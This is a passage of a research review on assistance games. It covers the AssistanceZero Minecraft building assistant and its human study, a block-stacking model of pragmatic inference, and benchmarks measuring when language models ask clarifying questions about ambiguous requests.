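4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a situation that is not yet in the tree, and runs the network on that situation to get four new outputs.
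5. It uses the rewards along the path, plus the value head's estimate for the final situation, to update the average results of the actions it tried.

After 100 simulations in training, or 20 in testing, the assistant generally favors the actions that the search tried most often.

The reward for placing a block depends only on what belongs in that location, so the program can average over 10^400 possible houses using just ten probabilities per location, or 11,000 in total. If the goal head gives a 0.8 probability that stone belongs in an empty location, placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If the probability is 0.4, the expected reward is −0.2, and the assistant does better to wait or work elsewhere.

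The search can also account for information that has yet to arrive, because the network makes new predictions about the goal after each simulated human action. In these simulations, waiting to see where the human builds can lead to more confident predictions, and so to better building, than starting at once. The assistant therefore has a reason to wait, as the theory says it should, without any bonus for learning. With so few simulations, the search cannot look very far ahead, so the value head has to account for any later benefits. The discount factor also limits these benefits. A reward 50 steps away is worth less than 8% of an immediate one, and a game can last 1,500 steps.

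To estimate the reward for the human's action, Laidlaw and colleagues use the goal predictions from after that action, because the action is evidence about the goal. If the human puts a plank on top of a wall, a plank probably belongs there. For the assistant's action, they use the predictions from before the human moved, because the assistant cannot see the goal and so its choice carries no new information about it. On average, this gives the same answer as using the later predictions for both players, but with less random variation.

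### Training the network

The training program alternates between playing games with this search and adjusting the network to reduce a weighted sum of five errors, or loss terms:

- the difference between the policy head's probabilities and those that the search arrived at;
- the squared difference between the value head's estimate and the discounted reward that followed;
- the error in the goal head's predictions, which is large when it gave the true house a low probability;
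- the amount by which the goal head's current prediction for an earlier situation has drifted from the one it made at the time;
- the error in the human action head's predictions, which is large when it gave the human's real action a low probability.

The training program can compute the third error because it has access to the true house, which the assistant never receives as an input. This error gives the network direct feedback on its predictions of the goal, whereas the PPO assistant normally had to learn about the goal from rewards alone. The fourth term is included because the goal head tended to overfit to the houses it had trained on most recently. In a smaller test, removing that term cut the share of the house that the assistant built from 25.2% to 18.1%, though the margins of error were about five points on each figure.

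Removing the network's memory had a much larger effect. The assistant's share fell to −0.6%, so on average it contributed nothing, as the theory would predict. PPO, however, had done slightly better without memory, perhaps because remembering the human's actions does little to help an assistant that has not learned to act on them.

With its memory and all five loss terms, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house in the main test, and the simulated human needed 158 block actions instead of 200. By subtraction, the human built roughly 53% of the house, compared with 71% when it built alone, so most of the assistant's work replaced the human's and the rest made the finished house more complete.

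AssistanceZero did just as well when the experimenters turned off the search during testing and used only the policy head, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation at test time. It may come partly from extra computation in training. According to the published settings, AssistanceZero trained on about 8.2 million game steps and PPO on about 4.9 million, and AssistanceZero also ran 100 simulations before each action. More training might not have helped PPO, which had settled into doing nothing, but the comparison does not rule out that it would have.

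With the released code, *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, people without a powerful graphics card can run the assistant without search by setting the number of simulations to one. The assistant then draws its actions straight from the policy head and does not compare waiting with building before it acts. During training, the policy head learned to imitate the search's choices, and it still responds to everything that has happened in the game.

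These results are averages over whole games, so they do not show whether the assistant held back more when it was less sure of the goal. A researcher could easily check this by comparing how often the assistant builds when the goal head's predictions favor one type of block and when they are spread over several. This would test the theory more directly than measuring the share of the house that the assistant completed.

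### Making a simulated human

The choice of simulated human determines what the assistant learns. Laidlaw and colleagues built eight human models.

Two of them learned only from the reward. One used PPO with a bonus for randomness, which approximates a person who usually chooses well but sometimes makes mistakes. The other used AlphaZero. Both had access to the goal and learned to build it alone.

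Three more learned by imitation, also called behavior cloning, which trains a network to predict a person's next action. The researchers recorded 18 games by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. The goal appeared in the game as a transparent blueprint. In half the games the person built alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the blueprint. One model learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from all 18.

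Eighteen games are very few for training a network, so the researchers randomly swapped block types to let a wooden wall in a recording also serve as a stone one. They also gave the models a memory. The simplified theory assumes that a person's next action depends only on the current state and the goal, but models with a memory predicted people's actions better. A memory may also let a single model represent players of different skill, because it can infer a player's skill from the early moves.

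The last three models used piKL, which combines imitation with search. Each runs a tree search for actions that bring the house closer to completion, but it starts from the probabilities in one of the imitation models, so it favors actions that a person might take. A single setting controls the balance between imitation and search.

The researchers scored the models in three ways. First, they measured how well each model predicted people's real actions, using cross entropy. This is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to what people did. They trained the imitation and piKL models on four of the five participants and tested them on the fifth. Second, they had each model build 1,000 houses alone and compared its speed with the people's. Third, they trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the other models. The table shows the first two scores for the reward-based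 models and for the versions of the others that used all 18 games. The cross entropies are for people building alone.

| Human model | Cross entropy | House completed after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

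If the cross entropies use natural logarithms, as is usual, the imitation model gave a person's actual next action a typical probability of about 15%. The piKL model gave it about 14%, AlphaZero about 0.1% and PPO about five in a million. The reward-based models built efficiently but were poor predictors of what a person would do next.

The imitation model, by contrast, predicted individual actions best but built far too slowly, probably because its small errors accumulated. One odd move leads to a situation that no recording covers, where the model's next prediction is worse. The search in piKL corrects for this by steering the model back toward the goal.

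Laidlaw and colleagues chose the piKL model trained on all 18 games. It predicted people nearly as well as the best imitation model, built at about human speed, and produced an assistant that also worked well with other human models. The match in speed is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers used speed to choose the balance between imitation and search. The model completed 60% of a house in five minutes with more weight on reward and 36% with more weight on imitation. They chose the version that completed 44%, close to the 42% people completed.

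The piKL model also plans as though its partner will do nothing, so its search does not favor actions that would teach the assistant, such as starting with the part of the house that reveals the most. Any teaching in its behavior has to come from the recorded players, who may have done some in the games with a helper. The assistant therefore trained mostly with a partner that was just building the house.

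### Comparison with training by imitation

Developers usually pretrain a language model by having it predict large amounts of text, then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates examples of good responses. Laidlaw and colleagues made Minecraft versions of both stages and compared them with AssistanceZero.

For pretraining, they had the imitation model build houses in 10,000 games and trained a network to predict the imitation model's actions without seeing the goal. They then used that network as an assistant, set to strongly favor its most probable predictions. Like autocomplete, the assistant acts when it is confident about what the human will do next and otherwise does nothing.

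They fine-tuned this network by training it further to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games. They tried 540 combinations of settings to find the best one, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain the result.

They tested all the assistants with the chosen piKL model, which is a better builder than the simulated human in the PPO comparison.

| Assistant | House completed | Simulated human's block actions | House built by the assistant |
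|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Pretraining | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretraining and SFT | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the human about 65 block actions, while the other assistants saved four or five. The difference in how much of the house was finished at the end is too small to be sure of, given AssistanceZero's 2.4-point margin of error.

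The pretrained assistant holds back when its predictions are uncertain, which resembles what the theory predicts. But it is uncertain about the human's next action rather than the goal. A person who wants a plain stone wall might place any of thirty blocks next, so no single action is very probable even when the whole wall is obvious. An assistant that reasons about the goal can start at the other end of the wall, while one that predicts her next action has little reason to, and even when it predicts correctly, it may only do what she was about to do.

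AssistanceZero had two advantages in this comparison. It had trained with the same piKL model that served as the human in the test, and it had practiced for millions of steps with reward feedback, while the fine-tuned assistant had only nine recorded games with a single expert to imitate. The comparison shows that an assistance game can make much better use of a few recordings by turning them into a simulated human to practice with, but not how imitation would compare if expert examples were as plentiful as they are for language models. AssistanceZero also did better than the fine-tuned assistant in a separate test where real players replaced the piKL model, which removed the first advantage.

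Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method they hope assistance games will replace. For language models, RLHF usually relies on people comparing two responses to the same conversation. In Minecraft, the equivalent would be people comparing two single actions by the assistant. But more than half of an assistant's actions are usually just movement, and it is hard to say whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. Standard RLHF methods also assume that only one agent is acting, whereas here the human is building too. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that SFT alone can often bring language models close to the performance of RLHF, but it is unknown whether that holds for a Minecraft assistant. The experiment therefore shows that AssistanceZero does better than assistants trained using only the stages that come before RLHF,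 but not how it compares with RLHF itself.

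## What the Minecraft assistant did with real players

AssistanceZero was trained with a simulated human based on recordings of five people, and it scored well with that simulation. To test whether it could also help real people it hadn't trained with, Laidlaw and colleagues had 16 participants build houses with it. The assistant was useful to these players. The study gives less evidence about deference, information-seeking and caution, partly because the game gave the assistant few chances to show them.

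### The human study

Each participant built a different house five times: once for practice, once alone, and once each with the fine-tuned assistant that imitates an expert helper, the AssistanceZero assistant, and an experienced human player. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, none of the helpers had seen the houses before, including in training, and only the participant could see the blueprint. Participants were told nothing about their helpers, including whether the three differed.

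People get quicker at building a house they have built before, which would favor whichever condition came last. The researchers therefore balanced the order with a Latin square, so that each condition came first, second, third and last equally often. After each round with a helper, the participant rated its helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Helper | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
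| Fine-tuned assistant | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

AssistanceZero's lead over the fine-tuned assistant is too large to be explained by chance differences in who took part. The expert human was probably more helpful than AssistanceZero, though their intervals touch.

The researchers also counted how many blocks each participant placed or broke with each helper, and divided this by the number for the same participant building alone. This measure counts an assistant's mistakes against it, because participants use extra actions to break its wrong blocks. With AssistanceZero, participants needed significantly fewer actions than alone (one-sided t-test, p < 0.05). Laidlaw and colleagues show the reduction in a chart but do not print an average.

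A one-sided test checks for a change in one direction only, so a smaller average change can pass it than a two-sided test. With 16 people, the average reduction has to be at least 0.44 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, compared with 0.53 for a two-sided test. If that standard deviation were 20 percentage points, an average reduction of 9 points would pass the one-sided test, but the two-sided test would require 11. The result is good evidence that the assistant saved people work on average, but it doesn't establish how much.

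Sixteen games are also too few to show much about rare failures. Even if the assistant had badly misread no houses, the true rate of such failures could be as high as 17% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). If a failure were as common as the misread goals in Woodward and colleagues' fruit-collecting games (12% of games with people), there would still be about a 13% chance of not seeing it in 16 games.

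### Corrections without an off switch

The best evidence of deference is how the assistant responded when players undid its work. In one recorded game, it built stone walls one block too tall. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then broke the others.

Some invented numbers show why a single broken block can have this effect. Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.7 to the tall wall and 0.3 to the short one. Suppose also that a player would break a given top block with probability 0.3 if it was wrong, and with probability 0.02, by accident, if it was right. After the player breaks one, the probability of the short wall is

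0.3 × 0.3 / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02) = 0.87.

Before the correction, breaking a top block had an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. After it, the expected reward of breaking another is 0.87 − 0.13 = 0.74, so the assistant should help take down the row. If players broke correct blocks by accident with probability 0.2, the probability of the short wall would rise only to 0.39, and the assistant should leave the rest of the row alone.

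The network has the information it needs for this kind of inference, because its input records which player last placed or broke a block at each location. Laidlaw and colleagues call the behavior emergent, meaning that nobody programmed it, but the assistant was probably corrected many times in training, since the simulated human earned a point for every wrong block it broke.

The researchers report that participants were impressed when the assistant broke several incorrect blocks after the participants had broken one or two, but they did not count how often this happened. Their questionnaire also asked whether the assistant had learned from its mistakes, but the answers record impressions. A count would show how often a correction led the assistant to fix similar mistakes, how often it put the broken block back, and how often it removed correct blocks as well. It would also show whether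 the assistant responded less to players who made more mistakes, as the theory predicts.

In the game, a player cannot switch off or pause the assistant, forbid an action or take away its control, and the assistant cannot propose an action and wait for approval. The player can only undo what the assistant has already done. The assistant cannot prevent this, although it could put a removed block back. The study therefore provides some evidence that the assistant learns from corrections, but it does not test whether the assistant would let a person stop it.

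### Learning about the house without asking

Nor can the assistant ask what the player wants, so it has to learn by watching, waiting or trying a block.

In two other recorded games, the assistant built after the player had revealed part of the plan. In one, the player dug the outline of a foundation and the assistant then dug out the inside. In the other, the assistant watched the player start a roof and continued it while the player worked elsewhere. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the assistant as understanding pragmatic communication, which means treating an action as a deliberate hint. A simpler explanation is that people who dig an outline usually dig out the inside next, whether or not they mean the outline as a hint.

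The examples also do not show that the assistant waited to learn. It might have been busy elsewhere, or had nothing useful to do until the player's work made the next blocks obvious. Experimenters could test this by varying how much the player's next few moves will reveal while keeping the assistant's current confidence the same. An assistant that waits to learn should wait longer when those moves will reveal more.

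The assistant can get information by trying a block, with little risk to its reward. If the player breaks a wrong block at the next step, the discounted loss is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 points, plus whatever the player could have done with that step. Ignoring the lost step, a block with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.16 points on average. An assistant that guesses and relies on the player to remove its mistakes can therefore do well under these rewards, even though the player may find it annoying. Laidlaw and colleagues do not report whether their assistant placed blocks for this purpose.

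### Why inactivity was not caution

Some of the Minecraft assistants did very little, but this does not show that they were cautious. The PPO assistant stayed inactive however much of the house the simulated human had revealed. The pretrained assistant held back only when it could not predict the human's next action, and it could copy a predictable action without estimating the harm this would do if the prediction was wrong.

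AssistanceZero estimates whether a block belongs in the house, so its decision to build or wait could in principle reflect caution. But the rewards give it little reason to be careful, because a right block is worth +1, a wrong block is worth −1, and either player can reverse a mistake. Suppose the assistant is 80% sure that a block belongs in an empty location and will know for certain in five steps.

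| | Place the block now | Wait five steps |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong block can be broken after five steps | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| A wrong block is permanent | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The first row describes the real game, where the assistant should build at once and fix any mistake later. Building the walls too tall and then removing the top row of blocks may therefore have been a good strategy. If blocks were permanent, the assistant would do better to wait. These figures ignore what else the players could do with the steps they use to place or break the block.

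The game also doesn't test whether the assistant becomes more careful when a mistake loses more points than a success earns, so the study provides very little evidence about caution. If a correct block earned one point and a wrong block permanently lost five, the assistant would need to be more than 83% sure before placing a block, compared with 50% if a wrong block lost one point. Researchers could retrain the assistant with larger penalties or blocks that can't be removed and check whether it waits for more evidence.

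### New houses and new partners

Every test, including those with people, used houses the assistant had not seen before. But these houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so their walls, roofs and proportions were probably familiar. The results show that the assistant could help build a house it had not seen, but not that it could help someone who wanted something very unusual.

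Laidlaw and colleagues also tested whether assistants could work with unfamiliar simulated humans. They trained one assistant with each of their eight human models, then tested every assistant with all eight for 100 games per pair. The table gives each assistant's median result across the eight models, including the one it trained with.

| Human model used in training | Partner's block actions | House completed |
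|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 241 | 87% |
| PPO | 227 | 89% |
| AlphaZero | 212 | 84% |
| Imitation, solo games | 204 | 87% |
| Imitation, assisted games | 190 | 85% |
| Imitation, all games | 201 | 88% |
| piKL, solo games | 181 | 89% |
| piKL, assisted games | 176 | 87% |
| piKL, all games | 182 | 88% |

The assistants trained with the reward-based models of people, PPO and AlphaZero, transferred worst. They saved their partners a median of 14 and 29 actions, respectively, while the three trained with piKL models saved about 60. With the AlphaZero-trained assistant, partners also completed slightly less of the house than when alone. Laidlaw and colleagues take this as evidence against modeling people as rational, or as rational apart from random mistakes.

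The usefulness of the assistant tested with people depended heavily on its partner. It reduced the block actions of its own training partner from 250 to 183, and those of the other two piKL models by nearly as much. It saved the model that imitated solo games only 17 actions out of 175, although it raised the share of the house completed from 59% to 70%. It made things worse with the PPO model, increasing the number of actions from 389 to 450.

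Laidlaw and colleagues found that all eight assistants, including the one that had trained with the PPO model, increased the number of block actions that model took. The model builds so fast by itself that an assistant may have little to do except interfere.

Success with the other piKL and imitation models is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because all six models learned from the same 18 recorded games. The human study is a better test, since real players can make mistakes, change their plans and adapt to the assistant in ways that none of the models do. The assistant was still useful with them. But the study included only one of the eight AssistanceZero assistants, so it does not show whether the simulated tests rank the assistants correctly.

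### When no move can correct the assistant

Corrections worked in Minecraft, where players could break blocks and had many steps to make themselves understood. A person has neither advantage in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-stacking game, where a robot can update its beliefs correctly and still be impossible to correct.

Two blocks are left to place, and the human goes first. Shape A needs both blocks at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose a point for each incorrect one.

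The robot reads the human's move literally, as if she were simply getting on with the job. Someone building A always starts at the side, while someone building B does so half the time. If b is the probability that the robot gives to A at the start, then after a side move it is

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

This is above one half only if b is above one third. Suppose b is 0.25 and she wants A:

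1. If she places her block at the side, the probability of A rises to 0.4. The robot still considers B more likely, so it places the last block on top and completes B.
2. If she places her block on top, the robot concludes that she must want B. It places the last block at the side and completes B.

The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that she never makes a mistake. If the robot allows for mistakes, her side move is weaker evidence. More generally, suppose k moves are equally good for the shape she wants, m are equally good for the other shape, and her move is good for both. After her move, the robot can favor the right shape only if it gave that shape a probability above k/(k + m) beforehand. If exactly the same moves are good for both shapes, her move gives the robot no evidence about which one she wants.

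AssistanceZero can have the same problem, because it trained with a simulated human that did not plan its actions to teach. If a player starts an unusual house in a way that also fits a common one, the assistant may keep building the common one. But a Minecraft player can respond by breaking a block. With the invented numbers for the stone wall, this multiplied the odds of the short wall over the tall one by 15, whereas a side move in the stacking game can only double the odds of A, and the robot's next move then settles the outcome. A player who can undo the robot's work, and has time to, can therefore overcome a strong wrong belief.

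### Treating the person's moves as lessons

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that interprets each move as a deliberate message. They call it a pragmatic robot, and it works out what the move means in stages:

1. It imagines a literal person, who picks any correct block for the shape she wants.
2. It imagines a literal robot, which interprets moves as if they came from that person but sometimes chooses the worse response.
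3. It imagines a teaching person, who picks the move that gets the best result from that literal robot.
4. It interprets the real person's move as if it came from the teaching person.

The literal robot's occasional mistakes affect which first move is best for a teaching person. Suppose b is 0.25 and the literal robot chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to its expected reward. If she wants A, starting at the side has an expected reward of 0.80, because the robot will put its own block at the side 40% of the time, and starting on top has an expected reward of −0.24. If she wants B, the expected rewards are 1.20 for the side and 1.76 for the top. She should therefore start at the side for A and on top for B. The pragmatic robot can then tell which shape she wants after one move, and it completes that shape whatever its initial belief.

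This solution works only if every possible goal has at least one best first move that it shares with no other goal, and making that move doesn't reduce the reward the pair can achieve. The proof that the resulting strategies are optimal also assumes a perfectly rational human. With a less rational human, the advantage of the right signal can be too small to rely on. If the imagined literal robot were ten times as sensitive to differences in reward, the advantage of the side move for someone who wants A would fall from 1.04 to about 0.04.

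The Minecraft game does not meet the first condition, because a player has about 20,000 possible actions and there are more than 10^400 possible houses. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games that need several steps of such signaling to future work. They checked their results computationally in the two-shape game, without human participants.

The main objection is that people may not be trying to teach. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, prove that treating a literal person as a teacher never does better, and can do worse, than treating a teacher as a literal person. The stacking game shows why. With b at 0.25 and robots that always choose the better response, the average rewards are:

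| Robot | Person | She wants A | She wants B | Average over both shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Literal | Teaching | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Pragmatic | Teaching | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When a literal person wants B and happens to start at the side, the pragmatic robot takes this as a signal for A and completes the wrong shape. At these odds, it does better on average than the literal robot only if more than a third of people teach. If A's initial probability were just 0.05, about nine in ten would have to teach.

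Milli and Dragan also tested the assumption on data from 60 people who had moved through small grids to reach a goal. Some tile colors were safe and others took away points, and the robot had to infer from a person's path which colors were safe. One group earned points only for their own moves. People in the other group knew that a learner would see their path and that they would also receive the learner's points, so they had a reason to teach.

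The literal robot did at least as well as the pragmatic robot even with the people who were trying to teach. The model of a teaching person fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations with this mixture of people, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. That drop explains only part of the result, because the pragmatic robot would still have been ahead at 90%. Real people must have differed from the teaching model in other ways too. Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted their behavior better did not solve the problem.

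Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot gives people more control over the outcome, even if its model of them is wrong. In their game, a person who knows how the pragmatic robot interprets her moves can get either shape, but with the literal robot she cannot get A if the initial probability of A is below one third. Both arguments can be right because they use different standards, average reward and control. The reply is most persuasive if people can learn the robot's signals after a mistake or two, which neither paper tested.

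## What language models do by default with ambiguous questions

Unlike the Minecraft assistant, a language model can ask in one sentence what the user wants, so it is easier to see whether it seeks information. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions in which annotators marked every reading they found. 575 of the questions were ambiguous, in the way that "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. The other 425 had one clear reading.

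### Recognizing ambiguity and acting on it

Su and Cardie checked the models' answers for accuracy and, in a separate test, asked the models to judge whether each question was ambiguous. They also had another model, GPT-5-nano, record whether each reply contained an answer, a clarifying question or a refusal.

Seven of the ten models answered in over 95% of their replies to ambiguous questions, and the other three in 86% to 93%. No model asked a clarifying question more than about 5% of the time. Yet when asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, eight of the ten correctly labeled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize ambiguity but do not reveal it unless asked.

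The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Ambiguous questions it called ambiguous | Clear questions it called ambiguous | Ask rate, ambiguous | Ask rate, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

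The second column of figures weakens the claim that the models recognize ambiguity. Qwen2.5-14B applied the label almost as often to clear questions as to ambiguous ones. If both kinds of question count equally, the ten models were right 51% to 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. Some of the apparent mistakes may be the annotators' own, because they missed readings of some questions, but the models were still worse at recognizing ambiguity than the 60% to 80% figure suggests.

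The theory predicts more questions when the request is less clear. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits this prediction, since it asked for clarification on 13 of the ambiguous questions and one of the clear ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked more often than any other model, but it did so on 28 ambiguous questions and 23 clear ones, which a general habit of asking would explain. The other models asked too rarely to show much of a pattern.

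The prompt may explain part of the low rate. Su and Cardie write that they asked the models to answer each question directly, but they do not print the wording. If the prompt said "directly", a model that asked a question would have been going against its instructions. A fair test of default behavior needs a prompt that allows the model to ask questions. The models tested are also older ones.

Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. Average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked about fewer of them: Sonnet asked about 0.3%, down from 2.3%, and Haiku about 2.4%, down from 4.9%. A good assistant should ask less when new evidence reveals the user's goal, but a passage about the 1982 film does not reveal which film the user had in mind. GPT-4o also called 62% of ambiguous questions ambiguous, down from 80%. Su and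 Cardie suspect that models treat relevant text as a sign that the question has a single answer.

### A simulated user who corrects mistakes

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their default prompt for AmbigQA showed the model an example of a direct answer and an example of a clarifying question, and told it to state any assumptions it made. The models still usually answered first.

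The researchers built a user simulator that holds a short list of preferences, the fewest details needed to pick out one reading. For the question about Annie, the list might contain only "the 1999 film". A conversation then goes as follows:

1. The model gives an answer or asks a question.
2. If it answers, the simulator checks the answer against the list and states any preference that the answer violates.
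3. If it asks about something on the list, the simulator states that preference. Otherwise it tells the model to use its best judgment.
4. The conversation ends when an answer fits every preference, or after ten turns.

GPT-5 does the checking, but the simulated user can state only what is on the list. The simulated user is therefore less likely to reveal the answer or invent new wishes than a language model that simply plays the user.

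Dutta and colleagues count three kinds of error. A wrong assumption is one where the user had to correct the model on a preference it had not asked about. A repeated question asks about something the model has already asked about or the user has already settled. An irrelevant question asks about something not on the list, and it counts for less early in the conversation, when many readings are still possible. A conversation with none of these errors is "clean".

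With the default prompt, GPT-5.4 made 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation on AmbigQA and Opus 4.6 made 0.88. About 32% and 31% of their conversations were clean, which is close to what a well-informed model would get by never asking. The test contains 1,142 questions with 3,649 readings, and each reading gets its own conversation. A model that always answers a question with the same reading is therefore right in one conversation per question, or 31% of the total. Real users probably favor some readings heavily, so guessing the most common one would succeed more often with them than in this test.

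The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 other instructions. In one prompt, they told it that the questions would be ambiguous and that it should always clarify before answering and make no assumptions. They call their own tuned prompt DisPO.

| GPT-5.4 on AmbigQA | Default | Told to ask | Tuned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated questions | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
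| Irrelevant questions (weighted) | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Length in turns | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Clean conversations | 32% | 25% | 39% |
| Final accuracy | 63% | 60% | 65% |

Telling the model to ask clarifying questions removed about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions, but it also made the model tiresome to use. After a user had narrowed a question, GPT-5.4 often asked about finer distinctions within the same point or asked the user to confirm what she had just said.

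Dutta and colleagues wrote the tuned prompt by having an automated coding assistant review 600 GPT-5.4 conversations, half from each of the other two prompts, and draft rules against recurring mistakes. Under these rules, the model should ask only about genuine ambiguities, put all its questions in one message, accept each reply as final, and not assume the best-known reading. The share of clean conversations rose on AmbigQA and on two other benchmarks, from 36% to 45% for database queries and from 20% to 32% for charts.

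Based on the figures in the table, the tuned prompt is better than the default if a wrong assumption is at least 0.9 times as bad as a repeated or irrelevant question. Telling the model to ask about everything is the best of the three only if a wrong assumption is more than six times as bad as one of those questions. These ratios don't count the burden of answering useful questions.

These results do not show that GPT-5.4 can tell when to ask for clarification, because the researchers told it in the tuned prompt that the questions were ambiguous, and every test question was. They did not test the prompt on clear questions, where it might make the model ask for clarification needlessly. They also developed the prompt on conversations from the same three benchmarks.

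Intent-Sim, a method closer to the theory, samples eight readings of the request and asks for clarification only if they vary enough. It made 0.86 wrong assumptions per conversation on AmbigQA, no better than the default. One possible reason is that the model keeps generating the same reading, in which case the problem would be its overconfidence in that reading rather than its decision to answer.

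### When the user's reply does not help

A clarifying question is useful only if the reply tells the assistant something. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested what ten models do after different kinds of reply. The researchers wrote or collected 1,020 ambiguous requests, each followed by a clarifying question, and continued each conversation in six ways. If the request is for a three-day trip, a precise user gives a city, dates and a budget. A vague user says somewhere in Japan in early spring, and a user who refuses to clarify says that anything is fine. Of the other three users, one goes off topic, one gives a contradictory answer and one gets a fact wrong.

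The prompt told the models to ask if the request was still unclear, and every reply had to begin with a phrase that marked it as an answer or a clarifying question. The benchmark therefore tests judgment rather than default behavior. At the first turn, where asking was always correct, the models asked 53% to 89% of the time. GPT-4.1 asked 78% of the time, compared with 0.3% in Su and Cardie's test. The two tests used different requests, but the size of the gap suggests that the prompt had a large effect.

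The next table shows how often some of the models asked again after the user's first reply.

| Model | After a precise reply | After a vague reply | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63% | 95% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 96% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6% | 68% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 37% | 27% |

All ten models asked more often after a vague reply than after a precise one, as the theory predicts.

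Assistance games predict that an assistant will get on with the task once a user has said that anything is fine, because another question will probably bring no new information. Nine of the ten models asked more often after a refusal like this than after a precise reply, which counts against the theory. They responded to the missing detail but took too little account of whether the user would supply it.

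Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too soon and that this gets worse as conversations go on. The first claim holds for some models, such as Qwen2.5-7B, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often asked too much. The evidence for the second is weaker than it looks, because the accuracy figures for later turns appear to count a conversation as correct only if every decision so far was right, and such a score cannot rise. That would explain why, for all ten models, second-turn accuracy is within about a point of first-turn accuracy multiplied by the average accuracy across the six kinds of reply. GPT-4.1's published accuracy falls from 78% at the first turn to 57% at the second and 56% at the third, but its third-turn decisions taken alone would be about 89% correct. For the small Llama-3.1-8B, the figure would be about 49%, so its decline looks real.

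The researchers also built ClarifyAgent, which splits the decision into five calls to the same model. One call tracks which details are missing, and another predicts which of the six kinds of user it has. Accuracy rose from 71% to 88% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 58% to 88% with Qwen2.5-7B. In assistance-game terms, ClarifyAgent has an explicit human model. The researchers used the same six kinds of user to write the test, which gave ClarifyAgent an advantage it would lack elsewhere.

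### Ambiguity that the model cannot see

These benchmarks treat ambiguity as a property of the question. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, argue that it also depends on what the model knows. Suppose a user asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. One model might know that Sterling Holloway did in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 one, while another might know only about the 2016 film. The question is equally ambiguous for both, but only the first model has two answers to choose between.

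Tang and colleagues distinguish a question's world ambiguity, which is the number of correct answers it allows, from its model ambiguity, which is the number of those answers a given model can produce. Under their rule, a model should abstain if it can produce no correct answer, give the answer if it can produce one, and ask if it can produce two or more.

The model does not know which of its answers are correct, so the researchers estimate the number with a procedure called CircleClar:

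1. The model lists every plausible answer, several times over.
2. For each candidate answer, it rewrites the question so that only that answer fits.
3. It answers each rewritten question several times.
4. The procedure keeps a candidate if it is the most frequent answer to its own rewritten question and comes up often enough.

On AmbigQA, larger models could produce more of the valid answers, but even the strongest model tested missed many of them. In most settings, counting the answers that remained after this procedure predicted whether the model should answer, ask or abstain better than asking the model to choose did. Telling the model the rule made little consistent difference.

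Model ambiguity partly excuses the models that Su and Cardie tested. A model with information about only one Annie has no basis for asking which one the user means. Better knowledge would help it more than a stronger tendency to ask.

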